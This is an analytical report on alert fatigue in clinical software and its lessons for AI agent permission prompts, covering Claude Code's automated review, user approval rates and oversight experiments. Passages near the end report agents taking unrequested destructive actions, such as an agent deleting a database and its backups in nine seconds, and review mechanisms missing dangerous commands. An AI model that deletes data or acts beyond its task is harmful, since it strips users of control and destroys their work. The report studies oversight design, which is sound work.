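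Clinical trial alerts did lose some of their effect over time. Embi and Leonard (2012), in *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, studied 178 physicians who received alerts asking them to consider patients for a clinical trial. The response rate fell steadily from about 50 percent to about 35 percent over 36 weeks. Health Data Management's *Study: Clinical Trial Alerts in EHRs Have Limitations* reports that referrals to the trial fell faster than responses to the alert.

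The two results are compatible because the alerts had different purposes. A vaccination reminder concerns the care of the patient in the room and remains useful whenever a new patient is due for a vaccine. The trial alert repeated the same request for months, mainly to benefit research. Physicians may have referred their most suitable patients early on, or decided that the trial wasn't worth the interruption. The trial alert also started with a much higher response rate than most of the New York reminders, so its rate could drop by more.

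Ancker and colleagues mention a theory that could explain both patterns. People tend to adjust how often they respond to a signal to match how often responding is useful, so they would respond to an alert less often only if it became less useful. Neither study measured usefulness over time, so this is a plausible guess. Researchers could test it by repeating an alert for months while keeping the share of correct alerts constant. The same test would be useful for an agent's permission prompts, since a user may see dozens in one session.

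If people respond to alerts only about as often as the alerts are right, they will handle rare dangers badly. A clinician who learns that 4 percent of alerts are right, and so responds to about 4 percent without reading them closely, will miss nearly all of the harmful orders.

### Removing false allergy alerts

Légat and colleagues describe two main causes of false allergy alerts. First, the software often warns about a whole group of related drugs, even if the risk of a reaction to most of them is small. Second, allergy lists mix true allergies with side effects such as nausea. *Using the Electronic Health Record to Facilitate Drug Allergy Delabeling* also cites findings that 30 to 50 percent of allergy entries lack the information needed to judge the patient's risk.

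In the Alabama data, only 9.7 percent of alerts were for the exact drug on the patient's allergy list. The rest were for related drugs. In 70 percent of cases the patient had received the prescribed drug before, and in 52 percent they had received it after someone recorded the allergy. Masud and colleagues suggest that the hospital could suppress between 52 and 70 percent of its allergy alerts on these grounds.

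The lower figure is easier to defend. If a patient received the drug only before the allergy was entered, that dose may have caused the reaction. Even a later dose doesn't prove that the patient tolerated the drug, because the researchers did not check what happened afterwards. They also note that some drugs, such as the antibiotic vancomycin, can cause a reaction in patients who tolerated them earlier. A safer rule would suppress the alert only if the patient had received a later dose without a reaction, and would not apply to drugs like vancomycin.

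Suppressing alerts for drugs the patient has already received might not make clinicians heed the others. Clinicians overrode 98.9 percent of alerts for patients who had received the drug and 98.8 percent for patients with no record of a previous dose, which suggests that a previous dose was not the main reason for overriding. They also overrode 98.5 percent of the alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions.

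The Boston clinicians were more selective. They overrode 74.6 percent of alerts for the exact drug on the allergy list, compared with 89.1 percent for other drugs in the same allergy group, and 77.4 percent of first-time alerts, compared with 89.7 percent of repeats. Differences in override rates between groups of alerts are a better sign of attention than the overall rate, though they don't show whether the decisions were correct. In Alabama the difference had almost disappeared, so the overrides there look more like habit than judgment.

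Alabama physicians told the researchers informally that they often expect the alert and choose a meaningless reason to get past it. The most common recorded reason was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", at 42.8 percent. Choosing reasons this way weakens any rating of appropriateness that relies on them, because the software records the same words whether or not the clinician intends to take precautions.

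A fall in the override rate after a hospital removes irrelevant alerts can also be misleading. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists overrode 93 percent of interaction alerts before such a change and 86 percent afterwards. Suppose there had been 100 alerts, of which pharmacists accepted 7. If the hospital removed 50 that they always overrode, they would accept 7 out of 50, and the override rate would fall to 86 percent even though they were no more attentive. The change would still spare the pharmacists 50 interruptions. To show that it also improved safety, the hospital would have to find that pharmacists were accepting more of the correct alerts.

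The survey mentioned earlier accompanied a similar clean-up, in which the hospital removed about 13,000 non-critical alerts a month. Prescribing did not change significantly. This suggests that the removed alerts had little effect on prescribing, and it gives no sign that physicians began to act on more of the remaining alerts.

Removing alerts can also prevent the opposite mistake, where clinicians obey a false alert. Beta-lactams are a large family of antibiotics that includes the penicillins, and an allergy to one often doesn't extend to the others. *Clinician Alert Interactions and Antibiotic Exposure in Beta-Lactam Allergic Patients* (Foster, Quartuccio and colleagues, 2026) describes an academic hospital that turned off its alerts about allergies to related beta-lactams. Before the change, clinicians had overridden 57.5 percent of these alerts, so a substantial minority had probably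 led them to change their plans.

After the change, the share of antibiotic-treated patients who received a beta-lactam within a day rose from 82 to 91.3 percent. Use of injected epinephrine, the emergency treatment for severe allergic reactions, did not increase, though this measure would miss milder or delayed reactions. Some patients had apparently not been getting suitable antibiotics because their doctors followed the alert. The hospital also trained its staff and revised its guidelines and order sets, so the alert change may not account for the whole increase.

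Correcting the allergy record is a more lasting solution because it stops the false alert wherever it would have appeared, but corrections are sometimes reversed. Légat and colleagues cite a study of patients whose skin tests had shown no penicillin allergy. Of the 55 who returned to the hospital within a year, 20 had the allergy put back on their records by staff without a proper reason. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* discusses software that could help keep records accurate by suggesting that an allergy be downgraded after the patient has safely taken the drug. Hospitals would then have to decide whether the software may change the record directly or only propose the change to a clinician.

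### Fewer false prompts from an agent

The same arithmetic applies to permission prompts. Claude Code's users approve more than 90 percent of them, but if one prompt in 1,000 concerns a harmful action, a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9 percent. The approval rate therefore can't show whether users are careless. It would be more useful to compare the share of harmful actions they refuse with the share of acceptable actions they refuse.

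A builder can make prompts more informative by narrowing what triggers them. A rule that stops every delete command is like an allergy alert for a whole family of drugs, since most deletions remove temporary files or other unneeded data. The software could instead stop only deletions that affect live customer records, exceed a set number of rows or remove data that has no backup. Ranking prompts by severity or adding hard stops may also help, but those measures change how prompts interrupt the user without removing the false ones. The builder should check what the narrower rule lets through, because removing false stops can also lower the catch rate.

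If a user approved archiving one customer's records last week, the software could skip the prompt when the agent proposes archiving the same kind of record, but it should first confirm that nobody had to restore the earlier records. A past approval shows only that the action went ahead, just as a past dose of a drug shows only that the patient received it. Approval to archive shouldn't carry over to deletion, even if the software puts both commands in the same category.

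## Which kinds of interruption change what people do?

After removing false alerts, a hospital still has to decide how the remaining ones should interrupt people. The mildest option is a passive notice, which needs no response. Stronger alerts require a click, a typed reason, a short wait or re-entry of the patient's details, and the strongest, a hard stop, blocks the order. In trials, requiring a click has had little or no effect. Making people retype details and blocking orders have changed behaviour more, but have also had greater drawbacks.

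The percentages in these studies can't be ranked together because some studies count the drug orders that clinicians drop after a warning, and others count the orders they place for the wrong patient. A drug warning has to change a clinician's decision, whereas a clinician who has opened the wrong record only has to notice the mistake.

### Notices that need no response

Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, reviewed 69 studies of alerts that appear while a clinician is prescribing. Prescribing improved in 58 of them, including all four that used only passive alerts. But none of those four was a randomised trial, and non-randomised studies found improvement more often (50 of 56, or 89 percent) than randomised trials did (8 of 13, or 62 percent). Prescribing can change for many reasons in the months after a hospital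 introduces an alert, and a simple before-and-after comparison cannot separate the alert's effect from those other causes.

One extensively studied passive design is a photograph of the patient at the top of the record. Clinicians sometimes order a drug or test for the wrong patient, for instance after an interruption. Researchers estimate how often this happens by counting orders that a clinician cancels within ten minutes and then promptly places for another patient.

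Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, examined 2.56 million orders from a Boston emergency department. Clinicians placed 133 wrong-patient orders per 100,000 when the record showed a photograph of the patient and 186 when it didn't. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the odds of a wrong-patient order were 43 percent lower with a photograph. The equipment cost less than $1,600, and clinicians had nothing extra to click. Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, found 40 percent lower odds with photographs in a children's hospital system.

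However, the patients photographed were not chosen at random, and the Boston trend over time fits the 43 percent figure poorly. After the hospital began its photograph campaign, the share of orders with a photograph rose by about 2 percentage points a month, or 26 points in a year. If photographs had the effect that the two raw rates suggest, the department's overall rate should have fallen by about 14 per 100,000 orders over that year, but the reported trend amounts to a fall of only about 2. Unless the paper gives that trend in the wrong units, something other than the photographs probably explains part of the gap between the two groups.

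### One click

A designer might expect people to take a warning more seriously if they have to answer it. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, tested this with alerts about combining warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, with anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen, which raise the risk of bleeding in patients taking warfarin. The researchers divided 1,963 clinicians into two groups. One saw the passive alert that came with the commercial software, and the other saw a customised alert they had to answer.

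The desired response was not to reorder the drug that had set off the alert. Clinicians responded this way to 25 percent of the customised alerts (114 of 464) and 28 percent of the passive ones (154 of 560). After adjustment, the odds of an inappropriate order were 22 percent higher with the customised alert, but the plausible range runs from 31 percent lower to more than twice as high. A modest benefit from the customised alert is therefore still possible, though the results don't suggest one.

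A confirmation step did slightly better against wrong-patient orders. In *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (2013), Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues randomised 4,028 clinicians to three groups and followed 901,776 ordering sessions. Clinicians in one group had to click to confirm the patient's identity before ordering, and their odds of a wrong-patient order were 16 percent lower than in the control group, with a plausible range of 2 to 28 percent.

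The type of mistake may explain the difference between the trials. A clinician who sees an unexpected name knows that something is wrong and has no reason to defend the order. A clinician who prescribes a painkiller with warfarin may already know about the interaction and have accepted the risk, and having to click gives them no new reason to reconsider.

Clicks can also record work that nobody has done. Chen, Cutrona and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools*, studied an alert that reminded staff at seven cancer clinics to ask patients about smoking. Of the 5,121 visits in which the alert appeared, staff clicked to confirm that they had completed the screening in 2,817, but the record contained the answers in only 1,647. So in at least 1,170 visits, someone confirmed the screening without filling in the expected form. Some staff may have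 written the answers elsewhere, and the researchers list tracking as one of the things to improve.

Postponing an alert took about as long as completing it. Staff spent an average of 53 seconds per visit completing the smoking reminder and 52 seconds postponing it. A second alert, which asked clinicians to discuss treatment with smokers, took 50 seconds to complete and 67 to postpone. Clinicians completed it in 938 visits and referred 22 patients to the quit-smoking clinic. That comes to about 13 hours, or 35 minutes per referral, excluding postponements. Clinicians may have spent some of this time talking with patients, which was the purpose of the alert.

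### A typed reason

Another design prompts the clinician to type a justification, which appears in the patient's record for colleagues to read. Researchers have tested it on antibiotic prescriptions for colds and other infections that antibiotics don't help.

The pilot trial, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, shows how easily a hospital could misjudge such an alert. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics at 24.7 percent of visits for these infections in the year before the trial and 5.2 percent in the year of the trial. A hospital that had switched on the alert without a comparison group would have credited it with a fall of nearly four fifths. But the clinicians who had to type reasons did not improve significantly more than those who didn't. The training module that all of them completed first may have contributed to the fall, along with other influences.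 The alert also had little room to show an effect because so few inappropriate prescriptions were left.

A larger 2016 trial by Meeker and colleagues did find an effect. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Behavioral interventions reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescription*, typed justifications lowered inappropriate prescribing further, and so did messages comparing clinicians with their peers. Return visits rose modestly where practices used both, so withholding antibiotics may have left some patients worse off. Each group contained only about four to seven practices, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

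Having colleagues see the reason may matter more than having to type it. The Alabama physicians who overrode nearly every allergy alert also had to give a reason, but they picked a meaningless one to get past the alert. A clinician who has to write "patient demanded it" where colleagues will see it might prefer not to prescribe. The antibiotic trials didn't compare typed reasons with menus, so this is a guess.

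### Making people wait or retype

The third group in the trial by Adelman and colleagues had to re-enter the patient's identifying details before ordering. Their odds of a wrong-patient order were 40 percent lower than the control group's (plausible range 29 to 50 percent). This is the strongest evidence for any of the designs meant to prevent wrong-patient orders, because the trial was large and randomised and tested retyping alongside a simple confirmation.

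*Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) describes an eight-week project that required doctors to type the patient's initials and birth year into a box when ordering. Wrong-patient orders fell by 35 percent. Doctors said they often noticed the mistake when the box appeared, before they had typed anything, so part of the benefit may come from the pause. A study by Green and colleagues supports this. Emergency clinicians had to wait 2.5 seconds before closing a patient-verification box, and wrong-patient orders fell by 30 percent in the short term. Clinicians backed out of about 1 in 200 ordering sessions because they had the wrong patient.

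| Design | Type of study | Change in wrong-patient orders | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph in the record | Observational | 43% lower odds | Under $1,600 of equipment; no extra step |
| One-click confirmation | Randomised trial | 16% lower odds | One click per session |
| 2.5-second delay | Emergency department study | 30% fewer in the short term | At least 2.5 seconds per session |
| Retyping patient details | Randomised trial | 40% lower odds | 6.6 seconds per session |
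| Retyping patient details | Eight-week project | 35% fewer | 6.2 seconds per session, 4.0 with practice |
| Limit on open records | Randomised trial | No reduction | Risky workarounds |

Even short interruptions add up to hours of clinicians' time over many orders. In the Boston emergency department, clinicians who saw no patient photograph placed wrong-patient orders in 474 of every 100,000 sessions. If retyping prevented 40 percent of these at 6.6 seconds a session, clinicians would spend 183 hours per 100,000 sessions to prevent 190 errors, or about an hour per error. A 2.5-second delay that prevented 30 percent would take about half an hour per error. These figures are rough because they combine results from different hospitals, and they count only errors that clinicians soon corrected themselves. Preventing one case of actual harm would take much longer, though retyping presumably also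 prevents some errors that nobody notices.

The delay looks like the better trade-off on these numbers, but the evidence for it is weaker. People may learn to look away for 2.5 seconds, whereas they have to find a birth year to retype it. It is therefore important for anyone copying the design to know whether the early 30 percent lasts.

Even a simple box can malfunction. In the eight-week project, the retyping requirement at first appeared throughout the hospital instead of only in the emergency department. During testing, some orders also went through without the box. Clinicians who identified a patient incorrectly could not place orders for that patient for the whole visit, so the software had accidentally created a hard stop. The team fixed these faults.

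The table's last row covers limiting clinicians to one open record at a time. US safety guidance recommended this in 2016 because clinicians had reported that they sometimes switched to another record to deal with an interruption and then placed an order there by mistake. In a later randomised trial of 3,356 clinicians, the limit did not reduce wrong-patient orders. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* explains that the guidance has dropped the rule because of this lack of benefit and because clinicians with urgent work described getting around the limit in risky ways, such as logging in as a colleague. An order entered that way is recorded under the wrong clinician's name.

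### Blocking the order

The group that had tested the painkiller alert also tried a much stronger one at two academic hospitals in Philadelphia. It applied to orders that would combine warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the antibiotic in the case of the 39 pills. Patients who take both drugs are much more likely to have bleeding complications. The alert, which Penn Medicine describes as a "nearly hard stop", blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both.

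The university's ethics board initially rejected the trial because the alert seemed so certain to work that withholding it from some clinicians would be unethical. The researchers eventually assigned 1,981 clinicians to either the new alert or standard practice, which relied on a call from a pharmacist. The desired response was again not to reorder the drug, this time within ten minutes. Clinicians responded this way to 57.2 percent of the near hard stops (111 of 194) and 13.5 percent of the alerts under standard practice (20 of 148).

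The trial began in August 2006, and the board ended it about six months later because four patients had not received a drug they needed on time. Two had waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. None of the four was harmed, but delaying either drug could endanger a patient with a serious infection or a blood clot.

If clinicians had responded to the near hard stop as they did under standard practice, they would have dropped about 26 of the 194 orders instead of 111. The new alert therefore stopped roughly 85 additional orders and caused four known delays, or about one for every 21 of those orders. With only four delays, the true ratio could be quite different. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many of the 85 orders would have led to bleeding, which the ordering figures can't show.

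The main measure also doesn't separate appropriate stops from harmful ones. A clinician who gave up on an antibiotic that the patient urgently needed would count as having given the desired response, so some of the four delays may have improved the alert's score. Any organisation that judges a hard stop by how many actions it prevents has the same problem.

After the trial, the hospitals kept the pharmacist's call. About 300 patients a year still received the combination, some for good reason, such as some patients with HIV. A pharmacist can hear the reason and let the order through, so a second person stays involved and a patient who needs both drugs isn't blocked by a form. But the call was also the standard practice in the trial, and clinicians dropped few orders under it, at least within the first ten minutes.

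### Saving the strongest alert for the worst danger

A hospital can limit the drawbacks of strong alerts by using them rarely. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) examined 71,350 alerts over a year at two academic hospitals that used the same service to detect drug interactions. One hospital showed alerts differently according to severity, with hard stops for the most dangerous combinations, while the other showed them all the same way.

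| Share of alerts that clinicians accepted | Tiered by severity | Not tiered |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |
| All alerts | 29% | 10% |

The 100 percent is little evidence of clinicians' judgment, because a hard stop leaves them no choice. Without tiers, clinicians heeded 34 percent of the warnings about the most dangerous combinations and overrode the rest, which suggests that they often missed these warnings among the others.

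Clinicians at the tiered hospital could still override the moderately severe alerts, yet they accepted them at nearly three times the rate of clinicians at the other hospital. This is the best sign in the study that sorting alerts helps people pay attention. But the alert designs weren't assigned at random, and the hospitals may also have differed in their patients, staff or other software, so tiering may explain only part of the difference. A higher acceptance rate also doesn't show that the accepted alerts were right.

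### An AI reviewer that interrupts only for serious problems

The designs so far use fixed rules to decide when to interrupt. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studies AI Consult, which uses an AI model instead. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, built AI Consult on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised internship.

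When an officer finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the model checks the record so far. If it finds no problem, a green tick appears. For a moderate concern, a yellow bell appears, and the officer can open it or ignore it. For a serious concern, a red pop-up interrupts the officer, who must acknowledge it before continuing. The officer can then leave the decision unchanged, so the pop-up is not a hard stop.

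Penda arrived at this design by trial and error. In an earlier version, officers had to click a button to ask for advice, and they used it in only about 60 percent of visits. For the new version, Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Early tests also produced too many red warnings about missing details in the patient's history, so Penda made that threshold more lenient. Penda added the green tick later because, without it, officers waited to see whether a warning would appear.

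A random half of the officers at each of 15 clinics got the tool in January 2025. For the other half, the software ran silently and recorded what it would have shown. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits, and physicians who did not know which officers had the tool rated a sample of 5,666.

In the first month, the warnings had little effect. Between 35 and 40 percent of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red warning, even though only one group could see the warnings. Penda found that most of the warnings were sound. It then sped up the software, coached the officers, and sent each officer their rate of unresolved warnings and their ranking among colleagues. The rate fell to 20 percent in the group that could see the warnings and stayed at 40 percent in the other.

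Errors followed the same pattern. Officers with the tool made 4.3 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it in the first month, which could easily be chance, and 12.7 percent fewer from March to mid-April. They also made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors in the later period. The pop-up looked much the same throughout, so the coaching, the feedback or the faster software probably explains the improvement. The study can't separate their effects, since Penda introduced them at about the same time.

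One death in the first month was that of an infant who came in with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. The model produced several red warnings that recommended giving oxygen, but the pop-ups did not appear reliably at that stage, and the researchers could not tell whether the officer had seen them.

Visits took longer with the tool, typically 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. A week later, similar shares of patients said they felt no better (3.8 percent with the tool and 4.3 percent without). OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

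The results depend on a very high base rate of errors. The tool prevented one treatment error for every 13.9 visits, a reduction of 12.7 percent, so the raters must have found a treatment error in about 57 percent of visits without it. They found one in 68 percent of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning about treatment, and still found one in a third of visits with a green tick. The 68 percent is far above the 7.3 percent of alerts that were right in the Seoul emergency department, but only moderately above the 57 percent without the tool.

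An unresolved red warning less than doubled the odds of an error. If only 1 action in 100 were harmful, an equally informative warning would be right about 2 percent of the time. This probably understates the model's accuracy, because the physicians who rated the visits often disagreed with each other, which makes any warning look less accurate. Still, a builder can't assume that most red warnings will be right for an agent that seldom makes mistakes.

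### The later trial of AI Consult

In a more demanding test soon afterwards, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and followed 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or having a missed diagnosis.

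Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0 percent of the others. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but that result could be due to chance. They designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. The tool's plausible effect ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

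Independent physicians did rate the officers' work more highly when the officers had the tool. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan were each about 70 percent higher. But the physicians judged written records, and a tool that prompts people to write fuller notes could improve the records more than the care. For example, antibiotic prescribing and high blood pressure treatment did not clearly improve.

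In the trial, a panel also reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92 percent of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5 percent of cases, partly in 57.3 percent and not at all in 23.2 percent. The panel considered only 28.4 percent of these responses justified. Even if it faulted all 232 responses that ignored the advice, it must also have faulted at least 484 of the 768 that followed it fully or partly. Counting a warning as heeded whenever the user changed something would therefore miss most of the unjustified responses.

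Unlike the first study, the trial added no incentives for using the tool, which may be one reason officers followed so few warnings completely. The trial also started four days after the first study ended, so some officers in the control group may already have learned from the tool. In the first study, the share of visits in which the model's first check was red had fallen from 45 to 35 percent among officers who used the tool.

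Catching a single error can still matter a great deal. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed a clinician named Njeri, who said that without the tool's warning she would have sent a child home. Instead, she referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment. Trials of this size can't measure how often that happens, because serious outcomes are rare in primary care. The researchers estimate that they would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest change in hospital admissions and deaths.

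Interruptions can also do harm if the advice is wrong. The panel rated 4.2 percent of the red warnings as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues) reviewed 1,469 records from the earlier, on-request version and found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8 percent. Penda's own audit of 100 cases from that version had found none. If the true rate was 7.8 percent, that audit would almost certainly have found several, so the two reviews probably used different standards for harm. A design that forces people to obey the AI reviewer would pass its mistakes on to the patient.

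### Matching the interruption to an agent's mistake

When an agent wants to delete old customer records, a builder first has to decide which mistake the interruption should catch. The agent may, for example, have connected to the live database when the user meant the test copy. This resembles a wrong-patient order, and the trial by Adelman and colleagues supports making the user type the database's name before a large deletion. A coloured banner reading "live" is more like the patient photograph. It takes almost no effort, so a builder can reasonably add it on observational evidence.

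Typing the name would not help with the seven-year cut-off, because the user could copy the name correctly and still approve the wrong deletion. The system could instead ask the user for the cut-off before showing the agent's figure. That would extend the retyping result to a decision, which none of these trials tested. Adding another "Are you sure?" button has less support, because requiring a response to the painkiller alert had no measurable effect.

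Asking the user to type a reason is worth trying when a colleague will read it. For example, the software could post the user's reason for deleting live data to the team's shared channel. If the reason only goes into a log that nobody opens, the user may soon type just a full stop to get past the prompt.

The builder should keep hard stops for actions that are both severe and rarely justified, and provide a quick way past them. If an agent tries to cancel a leaked password while the user is asleep, a hard stop on changes to access settings could leave the account open for hours. The Philadelphia hospitals went back to relying on a pharmacist's call instead of the near hard stop, and an agent could similarly contact an on-call engineer with authority to release the action. The builder should also count the necessary actions that the stop delays, because the number of blocked actions will look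 good even if many of them were necessary.

For everything else, Penda's experience supports quiet notices for moderate concerns and interruptions for serious ones, while the user can still change course. A warning about a customer email should appear before the agent tells a colleague that the email is on its way. The builder can also hide the reviewer's warnings from some users at first, as Penda did, and compare the share of serious warnings left unresolved in each group. If the shares are the same, the warnings aren't changing what people do, and the builder should check whether users can see them before making them more intrusive.

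## Do people stop dangerous agent actions at a permission prompt?

A hospital alert usually appears because the software has found something suspicious in an order, but a permission prompt often appears only because of the type of action. In manual mode, Claude Code prompts the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The user has to spot the rare dangerous action without a hint that anything is wrong. In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, about one person in seven spotted the dangerous action.

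### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

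The testers stopped the command 143 times (13.6 percent). Claude Code's automated reviewer blocked the same commands 937 times (89 percent). Anthropic also reports how often one stopped a command that the other let through, so we can calculate how often both stopped it and how often neither did.

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer blocked it | 137 | 800 |
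| Automated reviewer allowed it | 6 | 110 |

Together, the testers and the automated reviewer would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the reviewer alone. Those six were all that the testers caught of the 116 commands the reviewer allowed. If their misses had been unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16, so some commands were probably hard for both.

Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue can't be the main reason for the low catch rate, because testers approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands even early on. Fatigue may explain the fall, but so may differences between the testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start.

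Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, published these results to explain why it was making automated review the default. The testers also had little reason to protect the test environment, and might have read more closely if they had been working on their own company's customer database. But people tend to take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, and a dangerous command in the middle of routine work ought to stand out. The catch rate in ordinary use could therefore be higher or lower than 13.6 percent.

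It's also unclear how much the testers knew about programming, which matters because someone who can't read a command can't recognise it as dangerous. Anthropic's article calls them "professional testers", but a chart caption quoted by the developer Simon Willison (2026) on *Simon Willison's Weblog* calls them "paid developers". Willison accepts that constantly asking people to approve actions doesn't keep them safe, but points out that the automated reviewer still missed 11 percent.

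The published results don't include how often the testers or the reviewer stopped harmless commands. Without the testers' rate, we can't tell whether they were reading the prompts, because testers who refused 13.6 percent of all prompts at random would have stopped the same share of dangerous commands.

### What the approval rate can show

Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many click through by reflex. As with overridden hospital alerts, the rate alone can't show this, but it does mean that users refuse roughly 3 percent of ordinary prompts.

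If the testers refused ordinary prompts about as often as Claude Code's users do, they were four to five times as likely to refuse a dangerous one, so at least some of them were reading the prompts. After 50 prompts, the difference nearly disappears, with refusal rates of 5 percent for dangerous commands and 3 percent for prompts in general. The comparison is rough because the testers and users are different people doing different work, but it supports Anthropic's conclusion better than the 97 percent figure does.

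Most refusals probably have little to do with danger. If 1 prompt in 1,000 concerns a dangerous command and users refuse 13.6 percent of those commands, only about one refusal in 220 stops a dangerous command. The others presumably happen because the agent misunderstood the task or the user changed their mind. A company that counts refusals as evidence of safety would mostly be counting these harmless cases.

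In March 2026, Anthropic had put the approval rate at 93 percent. The rise to 97 percent could mean that users became less attentive, that the agent started proposing better commands, or that the users who refused most often moved to automated review and stopped seeing prompts.

### Why users reject more plans

Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the work plans it shows them, about 13 times the rate for individual permission prompts. So people don't agree to everything the agent proposes.

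Anthropic presents the difference as a sign that users examine plans more closely. That may be true, but plans also give users more to disagree with. A plan to delete old customer records might cover the cut-off date, the backup, the order of the steps and the tables to leave alone. A user who dislikes one of these can reject the plan, even if nothing in it is dangerous. Rejecting a plan is also an ordinary way to revise it before the agent has done any work, whereas refusing a command halfway through a task can leave the work stuck.

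Plans are also easier to judge than single commands. A plan usually describes the work in ordinary language, and the user can compare it with what they wanted. To judge a command, the user may have to work out its effects and remember why the agent needs it.

The 39 percent figure therefore doesn't show that people would catch more dangerous actions in a plan. To test that, researchers would have to put the same dangerous step in a plan for some users and in a permission prompt for others. Even if people did catch more in a plan, reviewing it wouldn't cover anything the agent decided to do later.

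### Users who switch the prompts off

Many users no longer see most of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without asking. Anthropic says that 5 percent allow any command, and another 43 percent allow programs such as Python, which can run almost any code the agent writes. If both figures are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule lets the agent do almost anything without asking.

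A user may let an agent run Python without asking so that they don't have to approve each test run, not realising that a Python script can also delete the customer database. Other users skip the prompts deliberately. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all permission prompts, and 62 percent of users have used this mode or clicked "don't ask again" for commands.

These habits also affect the approval rate, which covers only the prompts that people still see and so leaves out users who no longer review any commands.

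*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems that agents caused with files, and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them (28 percent). Some users had accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. If about a quarter of all sessions skip prompts, as in Claude Code, we would expect about a quarter of the problems to come from those sessions even if the prompts did nothing, so the 28 percent doesn't show that skipping prompts is more dangerous than answering them.

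Users who switch off permission prompts may still supervise the agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that this rose to more than 40 percent among users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to watch the work and step in when it goes wrong, instead of approving each action.

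This can work well for a bad file edit, which the user can notice and reverse, but it would not have helped PocketOS, whose agent deleted the database and backups in nine seconds.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with automated review in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. An AI model graded how harmful the agent's actions were and whether the user had asked for them. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with automated review.

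These sessions involved real work, so they usefully complement the experiment. But users chose their own mode, and people who choose automated review may do different work. The safety system might also flag milder problems in one mode than in the other, which would change the percentages even if the risks were the same. The results show that serious actions get past manual approval in practice, but not how many serious actions users stop.

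### When harmful requests are common

People stop a much larger share of bad requests in experiments where such requests are common. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 agent actions each. Half of the actions broke a restriction the user had set. Volunteers stopped 45 percent of these with an ordinary prompt, and 76 percent when they saw the original restriction, the exact action and a summary of how earlier steps led to it.

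Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people who did not work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks. The other 7, which Yan calls "overreach", went beyond the tasks and included buying a $25 airport lounge pass and reading private messages.

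| Experiment and type of review | Share of actions that were harmful or unwanted | Share of these that people stopped | Share of acceptable actions that people stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, permission prompts | One per session | 13.6% | Not published |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 50% | 45% | 8% |
| Hossain and colleagues, fullest information | 50% | 76% | 14% |
| Yan, prompt for every action | 39% | 60% | 6% |

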